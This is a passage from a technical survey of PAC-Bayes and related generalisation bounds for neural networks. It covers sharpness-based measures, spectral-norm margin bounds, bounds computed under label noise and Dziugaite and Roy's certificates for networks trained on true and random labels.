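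1. Take one fixed network. Its training error is an average over independent examples, so it rarely strays far from the test error. More exactly, the average of exp(*n* × kl(training error ‖ test error)) over possible training sets is at most *n* + 1, whatever the test error.
2. Average this over networks drawn from *P*. Since *P* doesn't depend on the training set, the two averages can swap places, and the limit of *n* + 1 still holds.
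3. By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity exceeds its average by a factor of 1/δ with probability at most δ. For the training set at hand, the average over *P* is therefore at most (*n* + 1)/δ, with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Switch from *P* to *Q*. For any quantity, the average under *Q* is at most KL(*Q*‖*P*) plus the logarithm of the average of its exponential under *P*. The KL divergence is the price of the switch.
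5. By Jensen's inequality, the kl between the average errors is no larger than the average kl. Dividing by *n* gives the bound, with constants that vary slightly between versions.

Step 2 fails if the prior *P* depends on the data. Only step 3 is probabilistic, and it involves *P* but not *Q*, so the bound holds for all posteriors *Q* simultaneously.

An experimenter may choose among several priors after training if the list was fixed before training. Dividing δ equally among *K* priors makes all *K* bounds hold simultaneously and adds only ln *K* to the KL term in each bound. Dziugaite and Roy use an infinite list of prior variances and give the *j*th a share 6/(π²*j*²) of δ, so even the hundredth variance adds less than 10 nats.

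The random initial weights don't depend on the training data either, so they can serve as the centre of the prior.

### Gaussian noise around the trained weights

The usual posterior for a trained network is a Gaussian centred on its weights *w*, with independent noise of standard deviation σ added to every weight. The simplest prior is a Gaussian with the same σ, centred instead on *w*₀, which is either zero or the initial weights.

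For a single weight, a draw from *Q* has the value *w* + *u*, where *u* is the noise. The logarithm of the density ratio is

((*w* + *u* − *w*₀)² − *u*²) / (2σ²) = ((*w* − *w*₀)² + 2*u*(*w* − *w*₀)) / (2σ²).

The noise averages to zero, so the second term disappears. Adding up over all the weights gives

KL(*Q*‖*P*) = ‖*w* − *w*₀‖² / (2σ²),

the squared distance between the centres divided by twice the variance. The number of weights doesn't appear, and a weight that stays at *w*₀ adds nothing.

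Neyshabur and colleagues, in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, split the resulting bound into three parts. With the constants of the square-root form above, it reads

test error with noise ≤ training error without noise + expected sharpness + √((‖*w* − *w*₀‖²/(2σ²) + ln(*n*/δ)) / (2(*n* − 1))).

Expected sharpness is the average rise in training error when the noise is added. More noise usually increases expected sharpness but shrinks the last term.

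If each of a network's 1.2 million weights moves by 0.01 during training on 50,000 examples, noise of 0.05 makes each weight add 0.02 nats to the KL divergence. The divergence is then 24,000 nats, and the last term is 0.49. Doubling the noise halves the term to about 0.25, and halving the noise raises it to 0.98. The best bound comes from the largest noise that doesn't cause many new training errors.

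The choice of centre can matter even more. If the trained weights have a typical size of 0.05, measuring from zero at the original noise level gives 600,000 nats and a last term of 2.4. Most of those nats come from the initial weights.

Sharpness alone cannot guarantee generalisation. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every weight doubles the noise level σ that the network can tolerate, so the network looks flatter even though its predictions are unchanged. The ratio ‖*w*‖/σ stays the same, which is a reason to consider norm and sharpness together. However, rescaling only some layers or units can change this ratio without changing the path norm.

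Neyshabur and colleagues also tested a worst-case version of sharpness, based on the most damaging small change to the weights. Among smaller networks, those trained on random labels were less sharp than those trained on true labels, the opposite of what a useful measure should show. They preferred to plot expected sharpness against KL divergence over a range of noise levels, because the way the bound adds the two is not tight. On those plots, networks trained on random labels had a larger KL divergence at the same expected sharpness than networks trained on true labels.

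### The measures used in experiments

A single number is more convenient than a curve for comparing thousands of networks. Jiang and colleagues defined several such numbers, and *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) divided them by the number of training examples and took the square root of each result. Zhang and Louis follow that convention, which is also used in the table.

| Measure | Formula |
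|---|---|
| PACBAYES_ORIG | √((‖*w*‖²/(4σ²) + ln(*n*/δ) + 10) / *n*) |
| PACBAYES_INIT | √((‖*w* − *w*₀‖²/(4σ²) + ln(*n*/δ) + 10) / *n*) |
| PACBAYES_FLATNESS | 1/(σ√*n*) |
| PACBAYES_MAG_INIT | √((¼ Σ ln(*V*/*v*ᵢ) + ln(*n*/δ) + 10) / *n*) |
| PACBAYES_MAG_ORIG | As above, but with *V* based on distance from zero |
| PACBAYES_MAG_FLATNESS | 1/(σ′√*n*) |

PACBAYES_ORIG measures distance from the origin, and PACBAYES_INIT measures distance from the initial weights *w*₀. The 4σ² is the 2σ² in the KL divergence multiplied by the 2 in the square-root form. The 10 accounts for choosing σ after training from a list of fewer than 20,000 values, since ln 20,000 is about 9.9. With 50,000 examples and a δ of 5%, the logarithm and the 10 give a minimum value of only 0.02, so the ratio ‖*w*‖/σ usually determines PACBAYES_ORIG.

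Jiang and colleagues find σ by binary search between a lower and an upper limit. At each step they add noise several times with σ set to the midpoint, and estimate the average training accuracy on random batches. The midpoint becomes the new upper limit if accuracy has dropped too far, and the new lower limit otherwise. The search stops near the largest σ at which the noisy network's training error is 10%. This works only if more noise means more errors, which they report was true of almost all their networks.

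All the networks then have about the same training error under noise, so they differ in σ and the norm instead. The 10% target is a convention. Choosing σ to minimise the whole bound for each network, or optimising a separate noise level for each weight as Dziugaite and Roy do, would give better bounds but take much more computation.

Before computing any of these measures, Jiang and colleagues merge each batch-normalisation step into the layer before it. Otherwise, rescaling that layer's weights could change the measure without changing the network's function.

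The magnitude-aware versions use noise proportional to the size of each weight, plus a constant ε of 0.001. Noise of one fixed size can flip the signs of many small weights, so even a small amount of it may ruin the network. Proportional noise avoids most of these flips. For these versions, the search finds σ′, the ratio of noise to weight size.

In the formula for PACBAYES_MAG_INIT, *v*ᵢ is the noise variance of weight *i*, and *V* is the single prior variance that makes the KL divergence smallest:

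*v*ᵢ = ε² + σ′²(*w*ᵢ − *w*₀ᵢ)² and *V* = ε² + (1 + σ′²)‖*w* − *w*₀‖²/*N*,

where *N* is the number of weights. These expressions make the noise proportional to how far each weight moved, whereas the search makes it proportional to the weight itself. The mismatch doesn't prevent comparisons between networks, but it means that the formula is not the KL divergence of the noise that the search tested.

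A less obvious problem is that the KL divergence in this formula again depends on the number of weights. If ε is negligible, the divergence is at least ½*N* ln(1 + 1/σ′²). With noise at 10% of each weight's movement, that is 2.3 nats per weight, or 2.8 million nats for a network with 1.2 million weights. The effect of network size can then be much larger than any difference caused by the labels.

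The flatness versions leave out the distance and measure only how little noise the network tolerates, so no theorem connects them to test error. They can still be useful correlates of it.

Jiang and colleagues also define worst-case counterparts, called sharpness measures, which are based on the most damaging change to the weights when each weight can change by at most α. A similar bound holds because Gaussian noise rarely exceeds a few standard deviations in any weight. For 1.2 million weights and a δ of 5%, α must be about six times σ.

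### From guarantee to measure

PACBAYES_ORIG is close to a bound on test error. If the search uses only noise levels from its fixed list, then with probability at least 1 − δ the noisy network's test error is at most 10% plus the value of the measure, apart from small errors in estimating the 10%. For example, a value of 0.3 would correspond to a bound of 40% on the test error.

That certificate applies to a network whose weights receive fresh noise at every prediction. In practice, people deploy the network at the centre of the posterior, without the noise. This network usually makes fewer training errors than its noisy copies, but the theorem does not bound its test error. Dziugaite and Roy likewise certify randomised networks and leave tighter bounds on the central network's error as an open problem.

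The guarantee is also vacuous when the measure is 0.9 or more, and such values are useful only if they happen to rank networks correctly.

If all the labels are random and there are ten classes, the network trained on them has a test error of 90%, so PACBAYES_ORIG must be at least about 0.8, except with probability δ. But a network trained on true labels might already have a value of 5. The measure could then stay at 5, or even fall, as the labels become random, without contradicting the theorem. The theorem guarantees a rise only if the measure is below about 0.8 on true labels.

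### A bound for the trained network itself

In *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017), Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro use the margin to remove the noise from the final result. They require noise small enough that, with probability at least one half, every score changes by less than γ/4 on every possible input, so margins change by less than γ/2.

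If the trained network misclassifies a test example, its noisy copies have margins below γ/2 on that example. And if a noisy copy has a margin below γ/2 on a training example, the trained network's margin there is below γ. Applying the PAC-Bayes theorem to the share of examples on which the noisy copies have margins below γ/2 therefore connects the trained network's test error to its own training margins:

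test error ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + 4√((KL + ln(6*n*/δ)) / (*n* − 1)).

The proof discards the noise draws that change the scores too much, which accounts for some of the larger constants. The noise is used only in the proof, so the bound applies to the network without noise, which is the one people would use.

The remaining task is to find out how much noise the scores can withstand. The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. Neyshabur and colleagues prove that, for small enough noise, the change in the scores is at most

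*eB* × (product of the layers' spectral norms) × (sum over layers of noise spectral norm ÷ layer spectral norm),

where *B* is the greatest length of an input and *e* is about 2.72. Gaussian noise in a layer of width *h* has a spectral norm of roughly σ√*h*, up to a logarithmic factor. This determines the largest allowable σ, and dividing ‖*w*‖² by 2σ² gives the KL divergence.

This σ depends on the trained weights, but the prior must not. The proof therefore fixes a grid of possible values in advance and loosens the bound to account for choosing among them. About 17 values are enough for a network with ten layers and 50,000 training examples.

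Ignoring constants and a small logarithmic term, the second term of the resulting bound is

√(*B*²*d*²*h* ln(*dh*) × Φ / (γ²*n*)),

where *d* is the number of layers. Φ is the product of the squared spectral norms, multiplied by the sum over layers of the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm. (The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared weights.) Multiplying one layer by ten and dividing another by ten leaves Φ unchanged, but rescaling a single hidden unit generally does not.

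The product can be very large. Ten layers with spectral norms of 2 multiply Φ by about a million. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that Dziugaite and Roy's numerical bounds are much tighter. Even in the most favourable case, where *B*² times the product is comparable to γ², Neyshabur and colleagues' bound improves on a bound based on VC dimension only if each layer's Frobenius norm is well below √(*h*/*d*) times its spectral norm. To meet this condition, the weight matrices must stretch inputs strongly in a few directions and weakly in most others.

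### Noise that differs by direction

The 2017 proof adds the same amount of noise to every weight, so the most sensitive directions limit the noise everywhere. In *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026) vary the amount by direction. They describe the network's sensitivity by a matrix *A* such that adding noise *u* changes no score by more than the length of *Au*. They then distribute the noise across directions to minimise an upper bound on the KL divergence. The solution puts less noise in directions where *A* is large and nearly the full amount where *A* is close to zero.

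The resulting bounds have the same form as the 2017 one, but different assumptions about *A* change the factor *d*²*h* ln(*dh*) in front of Φ. If *A* treats all directions within a layer equally, the factor becomes *d*²*h*², which is worse than in 2017 (about 109 times larger for ten layers of width 1,000). If only *K* directions in each layer matter, where *K* is the number of classes, the factor is *d*²*K*. For ten classes with the same network, this is about 920 times smaller than in 2017, so the second term of the bound shrinks by a factor of 30, ignoring constants.

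Other choices of *A* suit particular architectures. For convolutional layers, the bound can use the norms of the filters instead of the norms of the much larger matrices they generate. For networks with skip connections, each spectral norm in the product increases by 1.

Yi and colleagues describe their bounds as comparable to or tighter than earlier ones, but the improvement depends on whether a trained network satisfies the assumption about *A*. The low-rank case looks demanding because the proof needs a single matrix that works for all inputs. For any one input, a small change in a layer's weights can affect the *K* scores through at most *K* directions, but these directions generally differ between inputs. If no single matrix works for all inputs, the guarantee reverts to the looser *d*²*h*² version.

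## What a bound computed on noisy labels says about clean test error

The theorems behind path-norm and PAC-Bayes bounds assume that training and test examples come independently from the same distribution. If an experimenter corrupts each training label independently at random, the training set is still an independent sample, but from a distribution in which some labels are wrong. A bound computed on it therefore limits the error on test examples whose labels are corrupted in the same way. Many experiments plot the error on clean test labels instead, and the two can differ greatly.

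### Converting noisy error into clean error

Suppose there are two classes, and every label has the same probability *r* of being wrong. A prediction can disagree with a noisy test label in two ways. Either the label is correct and the prediction is wrong, which has probability (1 − *r*) × clean error, or the label is wrong and the prediction is right, which has probability *r* × (1 − clean error). Adding the two gives

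noisy error = *r* + (1 − 2*r*) × clean error.

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, traces this formula to Angluin and Laird (1988). It holds for any classifier, including one trained on noisy labels, because the test labels are flipped independently of the classifier's mistakes. Subtracting *r* from a bound on noisy error and dividing by 1 − 2*r* gives a bound on clean error. With a flip rate of 0.2, a bound of 0.35 on noisy error gives a bound of 0.15/0.6 = 0.25 on clean error. The conversion is exact, so the bound's failure probability stays the same.

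The CIFAR-10 experiments have ten classes, but the same reasoning works. A label redrawn uniformly from *k* classes disagrees with any prediction with probability 1 − 1/*k*. For a corruption share *p*, this gives

noisy error = *p*(1 − 1/*k*) + (1 − *p*) × clean error.

With half the labels redrawn, a network with 20% clean error has 55% noisy error. A bound of 60% on noisy error then implies a bound of 30% on clean error. With all the labels redrawn, noisy error no longer depends on clean error, so the bound gives no information about clean error.

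The conversion also matters for judging measures. If a two-class network keeps a clean error of 10% while the flip rate rises from 0 to 0.2, its noisy error rises from 10% to 26%. A measure that rises with the noisy error does so as a bound should, even though the clean error is constant.

Manoj and Srebro (2023), in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, analysed a case in which noisy and clean test error are both known exactly. Their learning rule returns the shortest computer program that reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones. If some program computes the true labels and the inputs meet mild conditions, noisy test error approaches 2*r*(1 − *r*) as the training set grows, where *r* is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 0.2 this limit is 32%, which corresponds to a clean test error of exactly 20%.

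A program that lists the mislabelled examples one by one would be long. A shorter program combines the true rule with a pseudo-random function that happens to flip the labels of exactly those training examples. On new inputs, that function still flips a share *r* of the predictions, and each flip is an error against the clean label.

### What noise costs in training examples

As long as the flip rate is below one half, the classifier with the lowest noisy error also has the lowest clean error. But noise makes classifiers harder to tell apart. At a flip rate of 0.4, classifiers with clean errors of 0% and 10% have noisy errors of 40% and 42%.

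Diochnos's survey works out the cost for a finite set of *M* classifiers, one of which is perfect on clean labels. Choosing the classifier that disagrees with the fewest training labels gives a clean error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of examples is at least

2 ln(2*M*/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2*r*)²).

The training set must be large enough to estimate every classifier's noisy error to within ε(1 − 2*r*)/2, and halving this tolerance requires four times as many examples. If *r* is unknown, any upper bound on it below one half can be used instead. Later work reduced the growth in the number of examples needed from 1/ε² to 1/ε.

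The table shows how quickly the penalties grow with the flip rate. The middle column gives the factor that multiplies any slack in a bound on noisy error when the bound is converted to clean error. At a flip rate of 0.4, a bound that is 5 percentage points too high on noisy error becomes 25 points too high on clean error.

| Flip rate | Slack in the bound multiplied by | Training examples multiplied by |
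|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.45 | 10 | 100 |

The theorem itself is of little use for large networks. For a network with 1.2 million weights stored as 32-bit numbers, ln *M* is about 27 million, so the formula requires over 5 billion examples to reach 10% error, even without noise.

### Where the conversion fails

The formula requires the same flip rate for every example. If the rates differ, a network with a lower noisy error can have a higher clean error. Suppose two classes are equally common, and annotators mislabel 40% of class A and none of class B. A network that gets 20% of class B wrong and none of class A has a clean error of 10% and a noisy error of 30%. Another network that gets 30% of class A wrong and none of class B has a clean error of 15% but a noisy error of 23%.

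Noise that depends on the input causes a similar problem, and it is common because people mislabel ambiguous images more often than easy ones. If the average flip rate is known and no input's rate exceeds some cap below one half, subtracting the average from the noisy bound and dividing by 1 minus twice the cap still gives a bound on clean error, but a weaker one. With an average of 0.2 and a cap of 0.4, the noisy bound of 0.35 from the earlier example gives a clean error bound of 0.75 instead of 0.25, while random guessing has an expected error of 0.5.

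Diochnos also covers malicious noise, in which an adversary gets random opportunities to flip labels and can base each decision on earlier examples. The training examples are no longer independent, so the standard theorems don't even bound error on noisy labels.

When the flip rate is unknown and the noisy bound is below one half, assuming too high a rate makes the clean bound too low. For example, if the true rate is 0.2 and the noisy bound is 0.35, the correct clean bound is 25%, but assuming a rate of 0.3 would give 12.5%. Assuming 0.1 would give 31%, which is loose but valid. A safe conversion therefore needs a lower limit on the flip rate. Zero is always such a limit, so any bound below one half on noisy error is also a bound on clean error.

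The survey describes a procedure for finding an upper limit on the noise rate, which the sample-size formula needs. The procedure starts with a guess of 1/4 and checks whether some classifier disagrees with clearly less than that fraction of the labels in a fresh noisy sample. If none does, it raises the guess to 3/8, then 7/16, and so on. It assumes that one classifier is perfect on clean labels and that the samples are large enough to measure every classifier accurately. A network that can interpolate its sample would disagree with none of the labels, so the procedure would wrongly indicate that there was little noise.

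### How much weight the KL divergence needs

The PAC-Bayes theorem holds for every posterior, but someone still has to choose one, and noise makes the choice harder. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, study the rule that picks the posterior *Q* with the smallest value of

*n* × H(training error of *Q*) + λ × KL(*Q*‖*P*).

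H is the binary entropy, H(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*), and the KL divergence is in bits. The first term is roughly the number of bits needed to record which training labels a predictor gets wrong. The weight λ sets how much one bit of KL divergence counts relative to one bit of the first term.

Zhu and colleagues compare the rule's test error with that of a reference posterior close to the prior, both on the same noisy distribution as the training data. The table gives the worst error that the rule can approach as the training set grows, computed from their formulas with the reference error set to 10%.

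| Weight λ | Worst limiting error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% |
| 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 5 | 12% |
| Growing in proportion to √*n* | 10% |

At λ = 1 the formula is 1 − 2^(−H(*L*)), where *L* is the reference error. Any fixed weight λ leaves some excess error, however much data there is. With λ = 0.5, the limiting error can be worse than guessing once the reference error exceeds about 11%, and it can approach 100% as λ shrinks towards zero. The excess disappears if λ grows with *n* but more slowly than *n*/log *n*. Setting λ above about 10*n* is too much, because the posterior then stays close to the prior and depends little on the data.

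Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, had already found the same limits for rules that choose a single predictor from a list. They also note that minimising training error plus a square-root complexity penalty corresponds roughly to a weight of √*n*. The PAC-Bayes bound in its square-root version has this form, so minimising it should put about the right weight on the KL divergence.

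Their hard case shows how λ = 1 fails. One good predictor has 10% error and a prior probability of 0.1. An infinite list of other predictors follows, each with 25% error, with independent mistakes and ever smaller prior probabilities. Far enough down the list, one of them fits all *n* training labels by luck. Specifying that predictor takes about *n* log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415*n* bits. The good predictor takes only a few bits to specify, but recording its mistakes takes H(0.1) × *n*, or 0.469*n* bits. The lucky predictor has the lower total, so the rule chooses it and has 25% error.

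The hard case differs from the noise that experimenters create by redrawing labels. The good predictor's mistakes aren't random flips, since the other predictors contain information about the label that it lacks. Zhu and Srebro note that their rule with λ = 1 eventually reaches the best possible error if the labels are independent flips of a function with positive prior probability. However, there is no guarantee of how soon. If the problem and the prior can get harder as the training set grows, the best limit they give for noisy error is 2*r*(1 − *r*), which converts to a clean error of *r*.

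Zhu and colleagues also connect the weight λ to Bayesian statistics. With λ = 1, the rule gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior for labels with random flips, using the flip rate that makes the observed labels most probable. Averaging over flip rates instead doesn't avoid the worst case, unless the prior on the flip rate changes with the training set size *n*. A weight above 1 corresponds to a prior that puts more probability on flip rates near one half, more strongly as *n* grows, so in effect the learner has to assume that the labels are noisier than they look. Whether full Bayesian averaging with such a prior always reaches the reference error is an open question.

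Networks that interpolate put all the weight on training error, like a rule with λ close to zero. The worst case for such a rule is very poor, but it is taken over priors as well as data. The shortest-program rule also fits every label, but its noisy error stays below 50% at any flip rate below one half. A real network's error depends on which interpolating functions its training favours.

### A bound for mixed clean and noisy data

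Xu, Deng and Pang (2026), in *NCSAM*, bound clean error directly from a training set with a share α of wrong labels. Their starting point is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains a network to keep its loss low even at the worst weights within a distance ρ of the current ones. With *m* = *n*(1 − α) correctly labelled examples, the bound is

clean test loss ≤ (worst nearby training loss)/(1 − α) + 1/((1 − α)√*m*) + √(*C*/(*m* − 1)),

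where *C* grows with the number of weights and with their size relative to ρ.

The proof applies a PAC-Bayes bound to the correctly labelled examples alone. Nobody knows which examples those are, so the proof bounds their loss using the loss on the full training set, which can be measured. The full loss is a weighted average of the losses on the correctly and incorrectly labelled examples, and neither loss can be negative. The loss on the correctly labelled examples is therefore at most 1/(1 − α) times the full loss, where α is the fraction of labels that are wrong. This factor is 1.67 when 40% of the labels are wrong and 2.5 when 60% are.

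The factor is smaller than 1/(1 − 2*r*), which is 5 at a flip rate of 0.4, but the proof obtains it by discarding information. If 40% of the labels are wrong, a network that predicts every true label has a training error of 40%, so the first term of the bound is 0.67. The exact two-class conversion would give a clean error of zero. Memorising the wrong labels would lower the first term, so only *C* could reflect any harm from memorisation.

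*C* is far too large for the bound to be informative. Xu and colleagues ran many of their experiments on ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights. With 30,000 correct labels, the last term drops below 1 only if the length of the whole weight vector is less than about a tenth of ρ. Trained weight vectors are much longer than that, so the bound is vacuous. Xu and colleagues report test accuracies but never compute the bound.

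The assumptions are also doubtful in practice. The proof assumes that the correctly labelled examples are a fair sample of clean data. This is true when labels flip at random, but Xu and colleagues motivate and test their method with noise that varies from image to image. Suppose that half of all images are easy, with no wrong labels and no network errors, and half are hard, with 50% wrong labels and 20% network errors. Hard images then make up only a third of the correctly labelled set, so the network's error is 6.7% on that set but 10% on all images. The proof also assumes that adding random noise to the weights doesn't reduce the average test loss, which seems plausible for a well-trained network but needs checking in each case.

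The training method corrects SAM's search direction for the estimated effect of wrong labels. On CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise, it reached 89.0% test accuracy, against 67.2% for ordinary SAM. This result supports the correction but is weak evidence about the bound, which applies to any weights, however they were trained.

### Adding random labels on purpose

Random labels can also help to certify a network. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *RATT*, start with a correctly labelled training set, add unlabelled examples with random labels, and train on everything together. If the network fits the correct labels but not the random ones, it must have low clean test error. For two classes the argument has three steps:

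1. Training used the mislabelled examples, so the network should fit them at least as well as it would fit new mislabelled examples. With two classes, its error on new mislabelled examples is 1 minus its clean test error. Clean test error is therefore at most 1 minus the error on the mislabelled training examples.
2. About half of the random labels are correct by chance. The error on the mislabelled half is thus about twice the error on all the randomly labelled examples, minus the error on the correct half.
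3. The correct half is just like the original training set, so the network's error should be about the same on both.

Together these give

clean test error ≤ clean training error + 1 − 2 × (error on randomly labelled examples) + sampling term.

If a network has 2% error on the original training set and 47% on the randomly labelled examples, the bound is 8% plus the sampling term. With 50,000 original and 10,000 added examples, that term is about 5 points at 90% confidence, whatever the size of the network. Garg and colleagues also show that 1 − 2 × (error on randomly labelled examples) is at most the Rademacher complexity, up to a small sampling error. The complexity depends on how well an architecture could fit random labels, whereas their bound depends on how well the trained network did fit them.

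Garg and colleagues prove the first step for classifiers that minimise training error exactly and, under a stability condition, for linear models trained by gradient descent. They assume it for deep networks. The assumption is reasonable, since training normally reduces error on the examples it uses, and none of their experiments violated the bound.

More classes make the bound looser. With ten classes, the bound rises by ten points for every point the error on random labels falls below 90%. The table shows results for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with one randomly labelled example for every five original ones. Garg and colleagues' predictions leave out the sampling term, which was 30.7 points, so the last column excludes it too.

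| Data and network | Predicted accuracy | Actual clean test accuracy | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, perceptron | 93.1% | 97.4% | 62.4% |
| MNIST, ResNet | 96.8% | 98.8% | 66.1% |
| CIFAR-10, perceptron | 48.4% | 54.2% | 17.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 76.4% | 88.9% | 45.7% |

The predictions follow actual accuracy fairly well, and even the guaranteed accuracies are above the 10% expected from guessing. But both depend on stopping training early or using regularisation. Networks tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones, and the bound is informative only after a network has fitted the correct labels and before it fits the wrong ones. Once a two-class network fits every training label, its error on the random labels is zero and the bound exceeds 100%, however well the network classifies new images.

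The method also requires the original training labels to be correct. If they are noisy, the method bounds noisy test error, and converting this to a bound on clean test error again requires the flip rate.

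## PAC-Bayes certificates for true and random labels

A valid certificate for noisy test error must be at least 50% on fully random labels with two classes, however well the network fits its training set. A useful certificate should be much lower on true labels. Dziugaite and Roy compared the two cases in 2017, with networks of up to 2.4 million weights. Langford and Caruana had computed certificates of this kind in 2001, but only for networks with two hidden units.

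### How Dziugaite and Roy compute a certificate

Dziugaite and Roy sorted MNIST's digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, with 55,000 training images. The network they used for the comparison has one hidden layer of 600 ReLUs and about 471,000 weights. They compute its certificate in six steps:

1. Draw random initial weights *w*₀ and run stochastic gradient descent until the training error is close to zero. This takes 20 passes through the data with true labels and 120 with random ones.
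2. Centre a Gaussian prior at *w*₀, with the same variance λ for every weight.
3. Centre a Gaussian posterior at the trained weights, with a separate variance for each weight. Then adjust the centre, the variances and λ together to minimise the square-root form of the bound. Error rates have no useful gradient, so a smooth loss that is never below the error takes their place. The optimiser draws fresh noise at each of 200,000 steps (500,000 for random labels).
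4. Round λ to a value on a list fixed in advance, and add the cost of choosing from that list to the KL divergence.
5. Draw 150,000 networks from the posterior to estimate its average training error, and add an allowance of 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points for sampling.
6. Put the KL divergence and this error into the binary form of the theorem, and solve numerically for the largest test error it permits.

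The theorem may fail with probability 2.5% and the sampling estimate with probability 1%, so the certificate holds with probability 96.5%.

Centring the prior at *w*₀ in step 2 helps because reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change its function. A prior centred at zero gives every ordering the same density, so the KL divergence includes the information needed to specify the one that training reached. For 600 units, this adds at most ln(600!), or about 3,200 nats. Averaging the posterior over all orderings would remove this term, but the resulting divergence is too hard to compute. A prior centred at *w*₀ already gives one ordering a higher density, and Dziugaite and Roy report that it gave much better bounds.

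The separate variances in step 3 keep the cost of unimportant weights low. A weight with posterior centre *w* and variance *s* adds

½ × ((*w* − *w*₀)²/λ + *s*/λ − 1 − ln(*s*/λ))

nats to the KL divergence. This is zero if the weight stays at *w*₀ and has the prior's variance, so the optimiser can return a weight to the prior for free if the network doesn't need it.

### The two certificates

The table compares training on true and random labels. The original network is the one gradient descent produced, and the randomised network draws its weights from the optimised posterior.

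| Quantity | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training error, original network | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Test error, original network | 1.8% | 50.8% |
| Training error, randomised network | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| Test error, randomised network | 3.4% | 50.3% |
| KL divergence (nats) | 5,144 | 201,131 |
| Reported bound | 0.161 | 1.352 (vacuous) |

Both bounds can be recalculated from the KL divergences by adding about 27 nats to each. The term ln(*n*/δ) contributes 14.6 nats. The listed prior variances λ decrease from 0.1 in steps of about 1%, and the optimiser's starting value is near the 370th entry, which adds about 12 more. A different λ would hardly change the total.

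For true labels, (5,144 + 27)/54,999 is 0.094 nats per example. The binary kl between the training error of 0.028 and a test error of 0.161 is also 0.094, so the theorem bounds the test error at 16.1%. The square-root form would have given a bound of 24.5%.

For random labels, (201,131 + 27)/54,999 is 3.66 nats per example. Half of that is 1.83, whose square root is 1.352. This is the penalty term without the training error. Dziugaite and Roy report it because a penalty above 1 already makes the square-root bound vacuous. The binary form cannot exceed 100%, but here it would give about 99%, which is no more useful.

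The KL divergence was about 39 times larger for random labels than for true ones. Network size had a much smaller effect. Across six networks trained on true labels, with 326,000 to 2.4 million weights, the KL divergence ranged from 5,144 to 8,558 nats and the PAC-Bayes bound from 16.1% to 22.3%. The randomised networks' test errors were all between 3.2% and 3.5%. A bound computed from held-out images was about 3%, so even the best PAC-Bayes bound was about five times as large.

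The 2015 path-norm bound did worse on the same two-class task. Dziugaite and Roy shrank the initial weights by a factor of 400 so that the bound would start low, and chose the most favourable margin scale. The bound still became vacuous within the first epoch of training on the true labels, before training error had fallen appreciably below chance. Penalising the path norm kept the bound below 100% only when the penalty was so strong that training error stayed at 20% or 30%.

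### What the factor of 39 measures

Part of the increase in the KL divergence is unavoidable. A randomised network with 11.2% error on random training labels has 50% error on new ones, and the binary kl between these rates is 0.34 nats per example. The theorem therefore implies that the network's KL divergence is at least about 18,800 nats, or 3.7 times the value for true labels, except with the small probability that the bound fails. The remaining factor of about ten is due to this posterior storing the memorised labels inefficiently.

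The optimiser also stopped far from the best available bound. If the posterior had stayed at the prior, its KL divergence would have been zero, its error about 50% and its bound about 52%. Dziugaite and Roy acknowledge that the training error would ideally have risen to nearly 50% while the KL divergence fell to near zero. The KL divergence would then have been lower for random labels than for true ones, though the bound would still have been much higher. Under the theorem, the whole bound must reflect the loss of generalisation, but the theorem does not determine how much of the increase comes from the KL divergence and how much from the training error.

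The experiment covers only the two extremes of corruption, so it doesn't show whether the certificate rises steadily with the share of corrupted labels. The random-label result also comes from a single architecture. Neither certificate applies to the original network. With true labels, the original weights stayed well within the region covered by the posterior. With random labels, optimising the bound moved the posterior's centre considerably, so the 201,131 nats apply to a network that has lost part of the original fit.

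### Better objectives and less demanding priors

Since the square-root form is loose for small training errors, researchers later tried other training objectives. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, trained randomised networks on two tighter forms as well as the square-root form. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, derived forms that are even tighter in some ranges. The table applies several forms to Dziugaite and Roy's result for true labels, where the training error *p* is 0.028 and the penalty *K* is 0.094 nats per example.

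| Form of the bound | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Square-root form | *p* + √(*K*/2) | 24.5% |
| Quadratic form, used by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | (√(*p* + *K*/2) + √(*K*/2))² | 24.1% |
| New form from García-Pérez and colleagues | *p* + *K* + √(2*pK*) | 19.5% |
| Binary form | Solved numerically | 16.1% |

Anyone can solve the binary form after training, so the simpler formulas matter mainly as training objectives. A looser formula makes the optimiser weight training error and KL divergence incorrectly against each other. García-Pérez and colleagues also showed how to differentiate the binary form directly, which removes the need for a simpler formula. On ten-class MNIST, their certificates ranged from 33.5% to 42.5% depending on the objective. After they corrected for the smooth training loss and tuned the weight on the KL divergence, all three objectives gave 31.5%.

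In their CIFAR-10 experiments on a five-layer network with 12,266 weights, two of the three objectives left the posterior at the prior, with a KL divergence of zero and a bound above 90%. The third ended with a larger divergence, about 2,800 nats, but a better bound of 75.6%. A low KL divergence is therefore evidence of good generalisation only if training error is also low.

García-Pérez and colleagues report no tests on random or corrupted labels. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues set out to compare objectives, priors and architectures, and do not list label corruption among their conditions.

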